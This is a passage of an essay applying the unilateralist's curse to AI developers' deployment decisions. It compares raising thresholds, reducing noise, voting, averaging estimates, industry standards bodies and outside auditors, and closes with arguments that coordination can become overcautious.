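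In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), however, many participants under a unanimity rule did vote to convict against their own evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. These groups had only three or six members. Companies bidding for oil leases also seem to learn some caution, but they learn it from repeated auctions, whereas a developer that deploys a mildly harmful system may never find out that it was harmful.

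The difficulty seems to be imagining what others know. According to *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026), voters in Esponda and Vespa's study did substantially better when they saw the others' votes before casting their own. This is a reason to show developers one another's actual estimates rather than ask each to imagine that eight others have refused.

### One careful developer among careless ones

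The best common threshold is the one that gives the best expected outcome if all the developers adopt it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when they do, no developer can improve the expected outcome by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that all agents want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any given evidence and can't communicate. A small change by one agent therefore has the same effect as the same change by any other. If all N agents make the change together, the effect is, to a first approximation, N times as large. Since no small common change can improve on the best common policy, no individual change can either.

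So a public-spirited developer has no reason to abandon the policy as long as the others follow it. Armstrong adds that the group could plausibly do even better by giving agents different roles, for instance by letting one decide for everyone.

The right threshold for a developer depends on how the others behave. Suppose eight careless developers deploy whenever their estimates are above zero. If all eight decline, the evidence against the system is very strong, and in the model of Bostrom and colleagues the ninth should deploy only if its own estimate is above 6.5σ, which in effect means it should never go first. At a gap of 1, however, this restraint lowers the chance that someone deploys only from 79% to 75%. If the other eight would never deploy anything, their refusals would carry no information and the ninth should use a threshold of zero.

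A careful developer may also be unwilling to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally. Because each developer would suffer the same harm either way, that harm doesn't affect its choice between leading and following, though a social planner deciding for everyone would take it into account. The paper also finds that a developer that trusts itself more than its rival will deploy sooner as the possible catastrophe gets worse. It calls this a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is distrust of a rival, which would have the same effect even if every estimate were exact. Raising one's own threshold corrects for noise but doesn't remove this motive.

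The correction, like a pledge to hold back, achieves much more if other developers join in, and most of the benefit comes from the last few to join. If five of the nine developers adopt a threshold of 1.45σ and the other four keep a threshold of zero, the crossing probability at a gap of 1 falls to 52%. If all nine adopt the higher threshold, it falls to 6%.

### Fewer developers, better estimates or a joint decision

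The table compares raising thresholds with other ways to lower the risk, for nine developers with independent errors. The harmful system is one σ below the line and the good one is one σ above it, using the original σ. The last column gives the average gain under the same prior as before.

| Arrangement | Someone deploys the harmful system | Someone deploys the good system | Average gain (in σ) |
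|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate decisions, threshold of zero | 79% | >99.9% | 0.15 |
| Only five developers | 58% | >99.9% | 0.21 |
| Only one developer | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Nine developers with half the noise | 19% | >99.9% | 0.30 |
| Nine developers with thresholds of 1.45σ | 6% | 97% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote of the nine | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.37 |
| Decision by the average of the nine estimates | 0.13% | 99.9% | 0.38 |

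Halving the noise cuts the crossing probability from 79% to 19%, about as much as removing eight of the nine developers. Halving the noise also has an advantage over removing developers, because the one left would miss the good system 16% of the time.

Reducing the number of developers may still help in ways the table leaves out. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can gain an advantage by neglecting safety. Extra teams can increase the danger in this model by giving each team a stronger incentive to do so. With fewer competitors, each developer would then set a higher threshold, and there would also be fewer estimates.

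If estimation errors come from having too little data, halving σ takes four times as much independent evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many tests a safety decision needs when testers look for harmful behaviour and find none. It assumes a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs at least 915 tests for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. According to the paper, 915 tests is well within existing practice, but 92,097 is beyond it.

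Allowing for several developers adds comparatively little to the number of tests needed. Each clean test strengthens the evidence by the same factor, so making the evidence nine times as strong takes only about 48% more tests. Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. More tests also can't correct a method that is unable to detect the danger.

Averaging works so well in the table because it replaces nine separate decisions with one, based on an estimate with a third of the noise. The gap therefore grows from 1 to 3 standard deviations. But averaging doesn't remove shared error. If half of the error variance is common to all the developers, the crossing probability after averaging is 9% instead of 0.13%. That is still much lower than the 52% for nine separate decisions with the same shared error.

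### How could developers pool their judgements?

The most direct way to lower the risk is for developers to exchange evidence and discuss it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this as a first defence, but they note that communication takes time, the parties may not know who else can act, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. People often still disagree after a full briefing.

If discussion fails, developers can leave the decision to the group without changing their own minds. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". They could obey an existing institution, hold a vote, or even let the tallest member decide. Letting the tallest member decide removes the bias towards action because only one person makes the decision. A vote is more accurate, and with five agents it does almost as well as perfect knowledge would. If a vote isn't possible, each agent can choose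 to go ahead only if it thinks a majority would approve. This helps even when the guesses are poor, provided the optimists realise that they are optimists.

Scientists have done something similar before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

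Deciding who gets a vote is harder. A vote among developers leaves out the organisations that judged AI too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether to give a vote to a party that intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding it seems fair and may encourage others to comply, but wouldn't stop it from acting.

In September 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. An essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates itself. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic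 AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies intend to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

Even a strong version of this body would have limited effect if it covered only its founders. If the three companies acted only on the average of their estimates while six other developers continued to decide alone, the crossing probability at a gap of 1 would fall from 79% to 66%. A body that tests models but can't stop a deployment would help only by improving its members' estimates.

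In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX reached a broader agreement to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The effect on risk will depend heavily on whether the auditors can block a deployment and whether the companies use the same ones.

Suppose auditors could veto deployments at all nine developers, and made independent errors as large as the developers'. If each developer had its own auditor, the crossing probability at a gap of 1 would be 20%. If one auditor served all nine, it would be 13%. With nine auditors, there are nine chances that one will be too lenient about a harmful system, whereas a single auditor's refusal stops every developer. The usual preference for a variety of auditors is right if they inform a joint decision, because their errors then partly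 cancel, but it can be wrong if each auditor clears one developer to act alone.

### Can developers be too cautious?

Much progress has come from people who acted when most of their peers would not. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American decisions on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. But Bostrom and colleagues note that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures, and that a wider vote including the public might have supported the leak.

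Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. They concede in the working paper that removing the curse could do harm where such deference persists. That objection seems weaker for AI developers, because competition pushes them towards deployment. Their other worry applies more directly to AI. A norm of acting together also helps groups that are already powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose members would otherwise stop cooperating. A standards body run by the largest AI companies could restrain dangerous systems or protect its members from smaller rivals.

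Armstrong (2016) objects that a market economy depends on innovators who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these innovators fail, but society gains from the few who succeed and can usually contain the damage from the rest. He therefore asks for extra caution mainly in areas where society is not set up to contain the damage, including future AI. He thinks large companies with new technologies need more caution than small ones, because they can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to reverse it. He also says disagreement is likely to be greatest about rare disasters, because data are scarce and conclusions depend on each party's model. On his account, σ is therefore largest and hardest to measure in the cases that most need a wide margin.
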